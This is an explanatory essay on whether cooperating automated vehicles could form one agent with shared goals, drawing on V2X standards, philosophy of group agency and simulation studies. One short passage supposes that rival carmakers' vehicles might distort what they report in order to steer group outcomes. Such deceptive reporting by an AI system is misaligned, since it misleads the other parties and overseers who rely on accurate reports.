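# Can Networks of Cooperating Autonomous Vehicles Become a Single Agent with Shared Goals?

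## What do connected vehicles tell each other, and what counts as a shared goal?

A connected automated vehicle drives without a human driver and exchanges radio messages with other vehicles, with roadside equipment, and sometimes with pedestrians' phones or a remote operations centre. Engineers hope these messages will prevent crashes and smooth traffic. A more philosophical question is whether enough communication could turn many vehicles into one agent with common goals, or whether they would remain separate agents that keep out of each other's way and occasionally coordinate. The answer depends on what the messages contain and on what makes a goal shared rather than merely similar.

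### What a car does alone, and what radio adds

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its standard J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), uses "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs all of what engineers call the dynamic driving task, including crash avoidance.

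FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded online taxonomy, lists the parts of the task as steering, accelerating and braking; monitoring the road; recognising and responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Controlling the vehicle's motion is an operational function, while planning a lane change is a tactical one. The task excludes higher-level strategic functions, which *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as setting the destination and the general route.

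A car working alone has only its own sensors, which cannot see through a lorry or directly detect what another vehicle is about to do. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) helps with both limits by letting a vehicle communicate by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment, networks or people. The roadside equipment is usually a roadside unit, a fixed radio that exchanges messages with passing vehicles and often has sensors and a computer. In 2012, a trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, ran V2X radios from several manufacturers in about 2,800 vehicles, and Toyota began selling cars with V2X in Japan in 2016.

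SAE International's standard for what vehicles do with these messages is J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation*, last revised in April 2025. Its scope, like that of the two earlier editions, includes a caution that nothing in the document should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Any group that forms over V2X therefore consists of members that can already drive by themselves.

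### Four classes of cooperation at a motorway ramp

*Detailed Concept of Operations* (2020), a planning document from the US Federal Highway Administration, works through a merge involving one vehicle on a ramp and two in the nearest motorway lane. Suppose instead that five automated cars from three makers approach a ramp with one roadside unit. Car 1 is on the ramp. Cars 2, 3 and 4 travel in that order in the lane beside it, with Car 2 in front, and Car 5 is alongside Car 3 in the next lane over. One maker built Cars 1 and 4, another built Cars 2 and 3, and a third built Car 5. Car 1 is taking a passenger to the airport, Car 3 is taking someone home, and no car has any data on where the others are going. The obvious place for Car 1 to merge is between Cars 2 and 3, but that gap is a little too short.

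J3216 sorts cooperative driving automation (CDA) into four classes, A to D. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025) orders them by increasing cooperation. FAME takes its definitions from the 2021 edition of J3216, and recent research such as *CoSafe* (2026) still uses the same four classes.

**Class A, status-sharing.** The motto in FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) is "Here I am, and here is what I see." In one example, roadside equipment at a crossing reports an approaching pedestrian, and a nearby car may use the report along with its own sensor data. In the Federal Highway Administration's merge, each vehicle must broadcast its location, speed, heading and brake status about ten times a second. At the ramp, Cars 2, 3 and 4 would learn of Car 1 while an embankment still hid it, and each would work out whether the merge was likely to affect it. Car 3 might slow down, although the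 message contains no request to do so.

In **Class B (intent-sharing)** cooperation, a vehicle broadcasts what it plans to do. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) gives the example of a traffic signal that broadcasts its next change, so that an approaching car can adjust its speed early and avoid braking hard. Car 1 would now send the path that takes it in ahead of Car 3, so Car 3's software would no longer have to predict it. The Federal Highway Administration asks for the intended path over at least the next 15 seconds, repeated about every 3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 90 metres between broadcasts, so the last plan it sent can be out of date. The design in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) allows at most one second between broadcasts.

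Under FAME's definition, a vehicle that receives a plan need not act on it. The Federal Highway Administration's own programme does require a response. A motorway car slightly ahead of the merging car must speed up, and one slightly behind must slow down. But this is a fixed reaction to an announcement and involves no agreement between Car 1 and Car 3.

**Class C, agreement-seeking.** The motto of this class is "Let's do this together." FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes it from Class B by whose behaviour a message concerns: a Class B vehicle shares a plan only for itself, while a Class C vehicle may propose one for another vehicle. The vehicles need both the ability and the authority to agree. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, two vehicles exchange a request, a response and a confirmation, then carry out the manoeuvre while sending status messages every tenth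 of a second. Each message names both vehicles and the manoeuvre, so that several negotiations can run at once without confusion. When the manoeuvre ends, both vehicles go back to announcing their own plans.

At the ramp, Car 1 could propose that Car 3 drop back by a car's length within four seconds. Car 3 could accept or refuse. If dropping back would make Car 4 brake, Car 4 would have to accept the plan too. The Federal Highway Administration proposes to measure how many attempts it takes before all affected neighbours accept. Even an accepted plan is not binding. FAME notes that a vehicle may depart from a planned action, depending on circumstances, and that every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) adds that coordinated action still depends on the planner and controller that receive the message, and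 each of the five cars has its own.

**Class D, prescriptive.** The last motto is "I will do as directed." According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), a road authority or a fleet's operations centre may direct specific actions, and the receiving vehicle carries them out. This class rests on a prior understanding that the vehicle will obey certain commands in certain circumstances, so it does not require willingness at the time. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes almost the same case as the ramp, in which roadside infrastructure directs a merge, supported by Class A or Class C messages among the vehicles. The roadside unit would direct Car 3 to fall back and Car 1 to speed up, without any bargaining.

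*CoSafe* uses a narrower form of command. At each time step, every car sends the roadside unit its position, speed, heading, planned path and data from its own view of the scene. The unit sends a replacement path only to cars it flags as unsafe, so if the five cars' own plans did not conflict, it would direct none of them.

The four classes rank how strongly messages affect driving, not how close the vehicles are to having a common purpose. Class D messages affect driving most but need a common purpose least. Car 3 can obey the roadside unit even if nothing in its software represents a smooth merge as a goal. Class C comes closer to making a joint decision, but vehicles can reach an agreement without sharing a goal, as rivals can when they bargain.

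### Destinations stay with each vehicle

The first edition of J3216 (SAE International, 2020) also limited its coverage of cooperation to the operational and tactical timescales of driving, excluding "strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". The second edition (SAE International, 2021) kept this wording, but the published scope of the 2025 edition does not include it.

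The deletion does little, if anything, to bring shared trips into scope. The new scope covers the functions and actions involved in conducting the dynamic driving task, and it refers to the current version of J3016 for the meaning of that term. The established definition, which FAME reproduces, excludes the same strategic functions in nearly the same words. The exclusion now comes from J3016's definition instead of the standard's own scope, and it holds for as long as J3016 keeps that definition.

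For the five cars, cooperation under J3216 therefore concerns only the few seconds of the merge. The cars do not exchange the information that Car 1 has a flight to meet and Car 3 does not. A fleet's operations centre can also assign destinations to its vehicles, but the standard does not describe this kind of dispatching.

The limit comes from the standard, not the technology. *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2018) reviews work in which cars that met at junctions exchanged messages and coordinated their routes. They reached their destinations up to 30% sooner than if all had taken the shortest road, and they only needed to coordinate in local groups at junctions. Each car still had its own destination, so the cars coordinated their routes without changing their goals.

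### Four things that look alike from outside

Talk of "cooperating" vehicles runs together four relations that a bystander at the ramp might not be able to tell apart.

The least demanding goal is avoiding collisions. Car 3 can do this without a radio by treating Car 1 as a moving obstacle and keeping clear of it. Messages make this easier, but each car's reason for staying clear concerns only itself and whatever it might hit.

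Coordinating separate goals takes more. Car 1 and Car 3 settle who goes where so that each can continue its own trip. Loke describes an auction in which vehicles bid for a stretch of road they all need, and each bid can reflect what the space is worth to that vehicle given its own goal. The auction may work very well even if the bidders share no aim.

Similar goals don't amount to a shared goal either. Drivers looking for parking all want the same kind of thing, so they compete for it. Loke cites simulations in which spreading information about free spaces barely shortened the search and occasionally lengthened it. In another scheme, cars shared where they intended to park and negotiated over conflicts. This coordination cut the time to park by up to 25%, but each car was still looking for its own space.

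A shared goal here means a single outcome for the group that each vehicle's planner works towards, changing its own part when that outcome requires it. Making way for an ambulance comes close. In Loke's description, all the cars receive the same message, but each must choose its own move so that together they open a path, which doesn't benefit any car's own trip.

A calculation shows how a shared goal differs from coordination. Suppose that Car 1 is delayed six seconds if it waits for Car 4 to pass, but not at all if it goes in ahead of Car 3. Going in ahead delays Car 3 by two seconds and Car 4 by one. Car 3 has no reason to make room if each car minimises its own delay. But if all five cars minimise the sum of their delays, *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅, Car 3 gives way despite its own two-second delay, because the total is then three seconds instead of six.

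The movement alone would not prove that the goal was shared. Car 3 would also drop back if a traffic rule required it, if the roadside unit ordered it, or if Car 1's owner paid for the space. The cars' response when the plan fails is better evidence. Suppose Car 3 accepts the merge but cannot brake as agreed because the road is wet. If the agreement was only a bargain between Car 1 and Car 3, Car 4 has no part in it and drives on. If the goal was to get all five cars through with the least total delay, Car 4's planner might open a gap behind Car 3 without a request.

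Being one agent is a still stronger condition. Five cars could all minimise the same sum and remain five agents. A group agent is a collective that has its own representations and goals, over and above those of its members, and acts on them. Deciding when a collective meets that description requires some philosophical theory. Central control does not settle whether the cars form one agent either. When the roadside unit directs the merge under Class D, several cars briefly follow one plan, but the plan is the unit's. The only agent at work may be the unit, or the road authority behind it, with the cars as its instruments.

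## What would make a network of vehicles one agent?

Philosophers developed the theory of group agency mainly for firms, courts and states. It applies to vehicles fairly easily because it concerns how a group is organised and does not require human members. List notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that his earlier book with the philosopher Philip Pettit used a robot as its motivating example of an agent.

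### Representations, goals and the capacity to act on them

On List's definition, an intentional agent meets at least three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its surroundings on the basis of these states. For example, a person goes to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there.

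The conditions don't require consciousness, emotion or moral reasoning, so animals and robots can meet them. Each of the five cars at the ramp probably does. Car 3, for example, has a representation of the lane, a destination, and a planner that connects the two. Some engineers require more of an agent. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) separates autonomy (running without outside control) from agency (interpreting and adapting goals), so a car can have a lot of autonomy and little agency. On the paper's scale from 0 to 4, automated emergency braking is at Level 0, and a car that can act on "take me to a quiet place" is at Level 2. The less demanding conditions are the useful test for groups, since a network that fails them will also fail the stricter ones.

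Why suppose that a group could meet the conditions, over and above its members? List gives an argument from indispensability:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it has the property.
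3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives are intentional agents.

The first premise rests on how social scientists work. Economists model a firm as a rational actor that maximises profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. The second premise is the rule physicists follow when they accept that gravity and electromagnetic fields exist. The justification is provisional because a better theory might not include the group.

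The argument covers only collectives that need this kind of explanation, which rules out, for example, the pedestrians on a street at some moment. List also excludes many groups that cooperate. When workers strike or villagers provide some public good, the individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions and all gain from the result. Joint action can be part of group agency, but it is not sufficient. Disagreement does not prevent group agency. Members of a political party may fight over its direction while observers still need to treat the party as one agent to explain what it does.

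The first premise relies on a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as if it had beliefs and goals and to predict its behaviour on that basis. If this works well and often, the thing is an intentional system. It works for a dog or a corporation, but the laws of physics are better for predicting the behaviour of the solar system.

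Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, express a version of this test mathematically. They compare a detailed causal model that includes every member of a group with a coarse model that represents the group as a single decision-maker. The group counts as a collective agent if the coarse model treats it as rationally pursuing a goal and gives the same results as the detailed model, including when someone intervenes on the parts. The interventions matter because a group might look purposeful in ordinary conditions by coincidence.

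One of their examples, an actor-critic system from machine learning, shows that a group can have a goal that none of its parts has. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither has the reward itself as its objective. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version, a coarse model with a single agent maximising the reward is still a valid description of the whole.

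Their second example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. Citizen *i* of country *c* receives the utility

*U*<sub>ci</sub> = *a*<sub>ci</sub>*q*<sub>c</sub> − *b*<sub>ci</sub>*q*<sub>c</sub>² − *d*<sub>ci</sub>*Q*²,

where *q*<sub>c</sub> is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* are that citizen's own constants. The coarse model gives each country one formula of the same shape, as if the country were a person. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences and checked how well the coarse model predicted each country's pollution, compared with a baseline that ignored the alterations. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others, the coarse model cut the prediction error by 95.0%. Under median voting it cut the error by 88.6%.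 When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the coarse model did 9.3% worse than the baseline.

This is a deliberately simple proof of concept, and the last case may have failed partly because it is hard to learn a model of a random process. Still, the rule for combining the citizens' preferences determined whether a country behaved like an agent. By analogy, more radio messages between cars might do little to make them one agent if the rule that turns the messages into movements stays the same.

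The same work shows how the test could be too easy to pass. Anything, even a stone, maximises a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy changes in some circumstances when the workings of the rest of the system change. They also proved that, under certain conditions on how the two models correspond, a group-level agent cannot be non-trivial if the strategies of its parts never change in this way. A car has such a fixed strategy if it always slows by the same rule when another car announces a merge, whatever rules the other cars follow.

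Pettit (2023) also starts from a minimal idea of an agent as a system that acts to achieve certain purposes, fixed or flexible. Two kinds of robustness separate such a system from one that reaches a result by luck. Situational robustness means that it keeps pursuing a purpose when its circumstances change. Internal robustness means that it does so when its own parts change, for instance when new members replace those who leave a group. The pursuit must also come from the system itself. A marionette can appear to reach for a cup in many situations, but only because a puppeteer adjusts the strings to serve the puppeteer's own purposes.

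### Acting together without becoming one agent

List's striking workers are one of many cases in which people clearly act together without forming a new agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from the philosopher John Searle. Picnickers scattered across a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributed the difference to their intentions.

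On Michael Bratman's account, which is the most influential, a shared intention consists of interlocking individual intentions. If two people share an intention to paint a house, each intends that the two of them paint it, that they do so by way of both their intentions, and that their more detailed plans fit together. If one plans to paint the house all green and the other all purple, they don't yet share an intention, even though both intend that they paint it. People who share an intention may have quite different reasons for joining in, as legislators from rival parties do when they pass a law together.

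Bratman requires each person to act by way of the other's intention, which excludes coercion. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) describes two gangsters who each pull a gun on the other and demand that they walk together. Each intends that they walk together, and they do, but neither can rationally intend both to force the other and to rely on the other's own intention to walk. Bratman's account uses only the ordinary intentions of individuals, so the walkers or painters remain two agents.

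Butterfill doubts that even these conditions are enough for acting together. Two enemies, Ayesha and Beatrice, are in a moving car. Each has a wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel, and neither is strong enough to steer alone. Each is willing to die to kill the other. Ayesha planned to force Beatrice over a cliff at gunpoint, but a jolt throws the gun out of reach. Ayesha then notices that Beatrice already intends the same crash, and Beatrice reasons the same way about Ayesha. Each now intends that they go over the cliff by way of the other's intention as well as her own, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them, yet each is merely exploiting the other. Butterfill accepts that the case is not decisive, since one could insist that the two do act together.

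Butterfill's alternative starts from the number of plans each person has in mind. Suppose two people must carry a table through a narrow doorway. In interconnected planning, each person plans their own part and adjusts it to what they know of the other's plan. In parallel planning, each person asks how two people in this situation should move the table, and makes a single plan covering both parts. If their plans match, neither needs to think about the other's plan.

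At the ramp, intent-sharing lets Car 3 plan around the path that Car 1 has announced, as in interconnected planning. Alternatively, as in parallel planning, each car could compute movements for all five and carry out its own part. If the cars used the same deterministic method and the same data, their plans would match without bargaining. If their data differed, Car 1's plan might have Car 3 open a gap while Car 3's plan had Car 1 wait. Parallel planning brings the cars closer to a single agent than bargaining does, but there are still five planners, each computing its own copy of the plan.

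Neither account covers much of what the participants owe each other when things go wrong. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) takes up this question by contrasting a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules are meant to coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. When drivers decide to travel somewhere as a convoy, the group seems to act "more like a single agent", with beliefs, goals and intentions beyond those of the individual drivers.

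*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) works through the convoy case in detail. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Even if both intend this and both know that they do, the arrangement is fragile. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention, and nothing in it stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. If B recognises a street and now knows the way, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A. Even if neither happens, each driver may wrongly suspect that it has. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on, and B, foreseeing this, may be afraid to stop.

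Their remedy is a joint persistent goal. Two agents have such a goal *p* when three things hold:

- They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it can never be true, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone, they continue to mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal".

An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has privately found that *p* is achieved or impossible and now has the goal of making this mutually believed. An agent that discovers the goal is hopeless may therefore stop working towards it, but Levesque and colleagues proved that it then becomes committed to telling the other agent. For simplicity, they assumed that the agents can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually, which is optimistic for vehicles communicating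 by radio in traffic.

At the ramp, Car 3 might find the road too wet to brake as agreed. If it is an ordinary agreement-seeking car, it may abandon the plan and keep itself safe. Joint commitment would also require it to keep trying to tell Car 1 until both had the same understanding of the failure.

The convoy is still not a group agent. Levesque and colleagues say that the group's intentions reduce to the participants' mental states, and Cohen and Levesque likewise hold that individuals ultimately have the beliefs and goals that produce action. The convoy looks like one agent from outside because its members have arranged their own commitments well.

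A group could also be one agent without its members sharing its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose research is funded by the United States' effort to win the space race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it and helps it pursue its goal, but cares only about a career and a mortgage. A participant in shared activity, however, arguably has to be committed to the activity's aim. So a network of cars could be one agent even if no single car represented the network's goal, and five cars with the same goal could still be separate agents working together.

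### Where the group begins and ends

We can call a network one agent only if we can also say what belongs to it. At the ramp, it is unclear whether the group includes all five cars, only the three that agreed on the merge, or the roadside unit as well. Lewis-Martin (2022) argues in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* that theories of group agency have neglected this question, and answers it by treating an agent as a system that produces and maintains itself, an idea from the study of living things.

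The idea combines operational closure with precariousness. A system is operationally closed if its processes sustain one another, so that A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. A plant's roots, stem and leaves do this. The system is precarious if each of these processes would run down without the others. A crystal is not precarious because it persists once formed. A system can also depend on things outside it. A plant needs the sun but does nothing to sustain it, and a business needs customers who are not part of it.

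Lewis-Martin uses this to separate group agents, such as corporations and universities, from "mere collectives", such as reading groups and couples, whose activity depends on the attitudes of their members. A group agent constrains its members and can outlast any of them. Apple, for example, did not fundamentally change when Steve Jobs died. On this account, the parts of a group agent also need not be human, so a company's parts include the software that runs its website and the machines that repair its other machines.

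Another philosopher, Raimo Tuomela, bases group agency on acceptance. In his example, John and Jane jointly intend to paint their house, and the pair is a group agent because they and others accept it as one. Lewis-Martin objects that members of large organisations rarely know or accept the group's aims so fully, and that an account based on acceptance overlooks automated parts. If acceptance can create a group agent for the length of a paint job, perhaps an accepted merge plan could create one on the ramp for four seconds, but it could not if a group agent must maintain itself.

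The five cars fall well short of the stricter standard. Each can already drive by itself, so if the radios failed, the merge plan would end but every car would keep driving. The roadside unit does not depend on these particular cars either. It may be necessary to a directed merge and still be outside the group, just as the sun is necessary to a plant without being part of it.

Self-maintenance is probably too strict as a general requirement, though. List counts a court with several judges as a group agent, although governments appoint the judges and pay for the building. But Lewis-Martin seems right that how a system works should determine its boundary, regardless of where an observer finds it convenient to draw one.

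A second account draws the boundary statistically. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once the blanket states *b* are known, the internal states *i* and the external states *e* carry no further information about each other:

*p*(*i*, *e* | *b*) = *p*(*i* | *b*) *p*(*e* | *b*).

A car's blanket would consist of what its sensors and radio receive and what the car does and transmits. Active inference is a theory on which agents perceive and act to keep a measure of prediction error low. Researchers in the field hold that such blankets can nest. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out three conditions under which several agents together form a larger agent. The first is that they influence one another only through their blankets. The outward-facing parts of the individual blankets then become the group's blanket. Automated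 cars meet this condition easily, since Car 3 has access to Car 1's planner only through what Car 1 does and transmits.

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, looked for a larger agent of this kind in a simulation of 100 birds. Each bird occupies one cell of a grid, can head in any of four directions, and infers its own heading from those of its neighbours. As the birds align, a blanket forms around many of them. Some birds in the blanket act as the flock's senses and others as its means of acting, and together they shield the birds inside from those outside. The flock keeps its general direction and approximate shape while its exact boundary fluctuates, and each bird goes on minimising its own error. On this account, the birds keep their own agency when they become part of a larger agent.

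The researchers then added a predator at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and another at step 35. Birds that sense a predator scatter at random and pass their alarm to their neighbours. In 500 runs, alignment collapsed sooner after the second predator than after the first, although the rule for spreading alarm was the same. Maisto and colleagues read this as a faster collective response, but the response was the flock breaking up. The result is good evidence that a flock is more sensitive to disturbance than scattered birds are, but it is only weak evidence that the flock pursues anything.

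Across 1,000 runs and all 4,950 pairs of birds, the team measured how much the birds' states revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. Single birds revealed no more than chance, but pairs considered jointly did reveal something about the second predator, just as someone must see both coins to tell whether they match. The team calls this implicit collective knowledge and suggests that the flock itself is a model of its situation, rather than something that has one.

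For cars, the difference between being a model and having one matters. Suppose Car 2 detects a slight swerve ahead and Car 5 detects a patch of glare, and only the two facts together indicate debris on the road. The five cars hold that information between them, but List's third condition requires that it guide what the group does. It does so only if some process combines the two facts and changes a plan as a result.

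A statistical boundary, or Markov blanket, is also easy to find. A jam of human drivers probably has one, since events outside reach the cars in the middle mainly through the cars at the edge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes new capabilities that emerge in a group from new goals. The flock may be an example of a new capability. On that report's account, a group's goal would depend entirely on the members' objectives but describe what the group as a whole pursues. A Markov blanket alone does not give a group such a goal.

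### Is the group agent only a fiction?

When people say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, a sceptic can reply that this is shorthand for what its managers intend. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, raises this objection against List and Pettit in particular. The objection is appealing for vehicles because people wrote all the software, and engineers can in principle trace each movement at the ramp to one car's planner. The sceptic can therefore ask what is added by counting the network as a sixth agent alongside the five cars.

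Pettit, in work developed with List, replies that some groups form attitudes that are not shorthand for anything their members think. A group that has to act consistently over time cannot adopt the majority view on every question, because majority views on linked questions can contradict each other. To stay consistent, it may have to adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. That judgement, rather than a tally of the members' opinions, then explains what the group does next. Pettit (2023) adds that individuals must acquiesce, and that the group must authorise a voice to speak for it, construct what that voice will say, and be capable of commitment.

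One rejoinder is that a procedure that keeps the group consistent also gives its members reasons to misreport their views to steer the outcome. If the members' strategies explain the group's judgements, the group's own attitudes again seem dispensable, which casts doubt on the first premise of the indispensability argument. Rival carmakers would have similar reasons to distort what their cars report.

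The rejoinder is serious for particular groups, but explaining something in terms of its parts can't always rule out a whole with goals of its own. Engineers can also trace Car 3's movements to individual processors and lines of code, and nobody infers that Car 3 has no destination. An explanation in terms of the whole car or network is justified if it predicts what happens under changes that nobody has tried yet, which is roughly what the test of Jørgensen and colleagues measures. A network of cars is unusually well suited to this test, because engineers can swap a planner, delay a message or change a destination and run the same merge again.

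In another form of the objection, there is a real agent, but it is someone other than the network. When people credit a puppet with a purpose, the purpose is real but belongs to the puppeteer. This objection is sometimes correct, and a theory of group agency has to allow for that.

### Five agency tests

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but together they support five agency tests for a network of vehicles.

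1. One representation. The network has a single picture of the road that guides its plans, or it keeps its members' separate pictures in agreement. Pictures that merely overlap are not enough.
2. One goal. There is an outcome for the whole network, and it settles the matter when the members' own goals conflict.
3. Action guided by both. The vehicles move as they do because of that picture and that goal, so a change in either changes the movements accordingly.
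4. Robustness. The network goes on pursuing the goal when vehicles join, leave or fail, and when the situation changes.
5. Control from within. The processes that choose the network's actions belong to the network, and no outside party works it like a marionette.

The first three tests adapt List's conditions, and the other two come from Pettit. The second requires more than a goal, because a group whose members disagree can be an agent only if something other than each member's own preference decides what the group does. A network can also meet the tests to a degree. For example, its vehicles might keep their pictures of their surroundings in agreement for most of a journey and lose that agreement in a tunnel.

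If the five cars at the ramp only report their positions or announce their paths, they fail the first test. Each still has its own picture of the situation, improved by the others' messages, and its own trip to complete. An agreement between Cars 1, 3 and 4 goes further, because for a few seconds their three planners act on the same accepted plan. But the agreement can be a bargain among separate goals, which fails the second test. It is also tied to particular vehicles. If Car 3 takes an exit before the merge, Car 1 has to negotiate again with whichever car is now beside it, and no group goal carries over to the new negotiation.

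When the roadside unit directs the merge, one picture of the situation and one goal may well govern everything that happens. The result on the fifth test then depends on whether the group includes the unit. If the group is only the five cars, the unit controls them from outside. If the group includes the unit, control comes from within, but the cars contribute little beyond sensors and wheels. It would then be more natural to describe a single agent that uses five cars than to say that the cars have become one agent.

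The most promising version has all five cars minimise their total delay. If they also keep their data in agreement, they pass the first three tests while the merge lasts. Their makers chose the goal, but the cars are not marionettes, because the makers wrote it into the planners in advance and do not choose the cars' movements as they happen. Car 3 counts as an agent even though somebody programmed it too. The weak point is robustness, because if Car 3 were replaced by a car whose software minimised only its own delay, the new car would not accept the two-second loss. The other four could still minimise their own total by planning around it, as they would around a lorry, but the group would then have four members and Car 1 would wait the full six seconds.

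## Which communication architectures can give vehicles a shared picture and plan?

If five cars separately plan how to minimise their total delay, they need nearly the same data, or their plans may not match. How closely their data can agree depends on what the cars send, how long it takes to arrive, and which computer combines it.

### From one car's sensor to another car's brakes

Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CooperDrive*, fitted two Toyota minivans with lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), satellite positioning and prototype radios, and drove them through junctions with blocked views. Their system can be used to follow a message all the way from one vehicle's sensor to another's controls. Suppose an old van without a radio is on the ramp ahead of Car 1, and the embankment hides it from Car 3. If both cars ran CooperDrive, the steps would be these:

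1. Car 1's lidar scans its surroundings. A neural network turns the scan into a view from above and extracts a list of objects, each a box with a position, size, heading, speed and type.
2. Car 1 finds its own position by matching fixed features, such as kerbs and walls, to a stored map. It can then give the van's position in coordinates that Car 3 also uses.
3. Car 1 sends its own position and its list of objects by radio.
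4. Car 3 adds the van to the objects that its own sensors have found. It gives a remote detection less weight if the data are old, uncertain or from a less trusted source.
5. Car 3's planner predicts where the van will go, looks for conflicts with its own path, and limits its speed accordingly.
6. A second planning stage turns the limit into a smooth path and speed, which the controller carries out by steering and braking.

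In step 5, the highest speed allowed at each point on the road is

*v*<sub>max</sub> = min(*v*<sub>map</sub>, *v*<sub>stop</sub>, *v*<sub>curve</sub>), where *v*<sub>stop</sub> = √(2*a*Δ*s*).

The three terms are the legal limit, the speed from which the car can still stop in time, and the highest comfortable speed for the bend. Here *a* is the hardest braking the planner allows, and Δ*s* is the distance to the nearest stop line or conflict. If *a* is 3 m/s² and the conflict is 100 metres ahead, *v*<sub>stop</sub> is about 24.5 m/s, so a car travelling at 30 m/s has to slow down.

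When the minivans shared detections in the road tests, the shortest predicted time to a collision rose from 2.05 to 6.62 seconds, and the proportion of planning steps that broke a safety constraint fell from 18% to 2%. This is good evidence that a shared detection can improve how a real car drives. However, the receiving car kept its ordinary planner, and in the formula an extra object can lower *v*<sub>max</sub> but never raise it. The message makes Car 3 more cautious but doesn't give it the goal of helping Car 1.

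### Four kinds of message

SAE International and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) write most of the message standards. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the messages progress from a vehicle's own status to hazards, then to the objects it detects, and finally to its plans. The sizes and rates below are simulation settings from *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues, 2026).

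| Message | Contents | Size and rate | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The sender's position, speed and heading | 199 bytes, 10 per second | Cooperative Awareness Message (ETSI), Basic Safety Message (SAE) |
| Hazard | An event, such as an obstacle on the road | Sent when the event occurs | Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (ETSI) |
| Collective perception | Objects the sender has detected, and the area its sensors cover | 121 bytes plus 52 per object, 10 per second | Collective Perception Message (ETSI, 2023), Sensor Data Sharing Message (SAE) |
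| Manoeuvre coordination | Planned paths, requests and replies | 329 bytes, 10 per second | Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message (SAE J3186, 2023), Maneuver Coordination Message (ETSI, draft) |

The manoeuvre messages are the least settled. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe the European one as standardised, but other 2026 work still cites it as a draft. The message's size also depends heavily on how a vehicle encodes its path. In a test with four vehicles, *AutoMCM* (2021) found that a manoeuvre message containing a path was more than ten times as large as a status message.

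The SAE version comes closest to a shared plan. It lists the participants and divides the manoeuvre into parts, each with the vehicle that performs it and the stretch of road it needs (*V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, 2022). For an overtaking manoeuvre, the slower car changes lanes in one part and the faster car passes in the next. A single message could likewise cover Car 3 dropping back and Car 1 moving in. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-Assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) proposed a separate section of the European message for suggestions from a roadside unit.

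However, vehicles do not have to announce their planned paths. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the path was optional in SAE's manoeuvre message and still under discussion for ETSI's. ETSI had also decided that the next release of its status message would allow vehicles to include a future path about once a second.

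The same team simulated lane changes on a six-lane motorway to measure how much these paths matter. When cars assumed that their neighbours would hold a constant speed, 57% of coordinated lane changes succeeded in light traffic and 41% in denser traffic. With shared paths, the success rates rose to 85% and 79%. The gain on a real road would probably be smaller, because the simulation gave each car nearly exact paths for vehicles up to 500 metres ahead.

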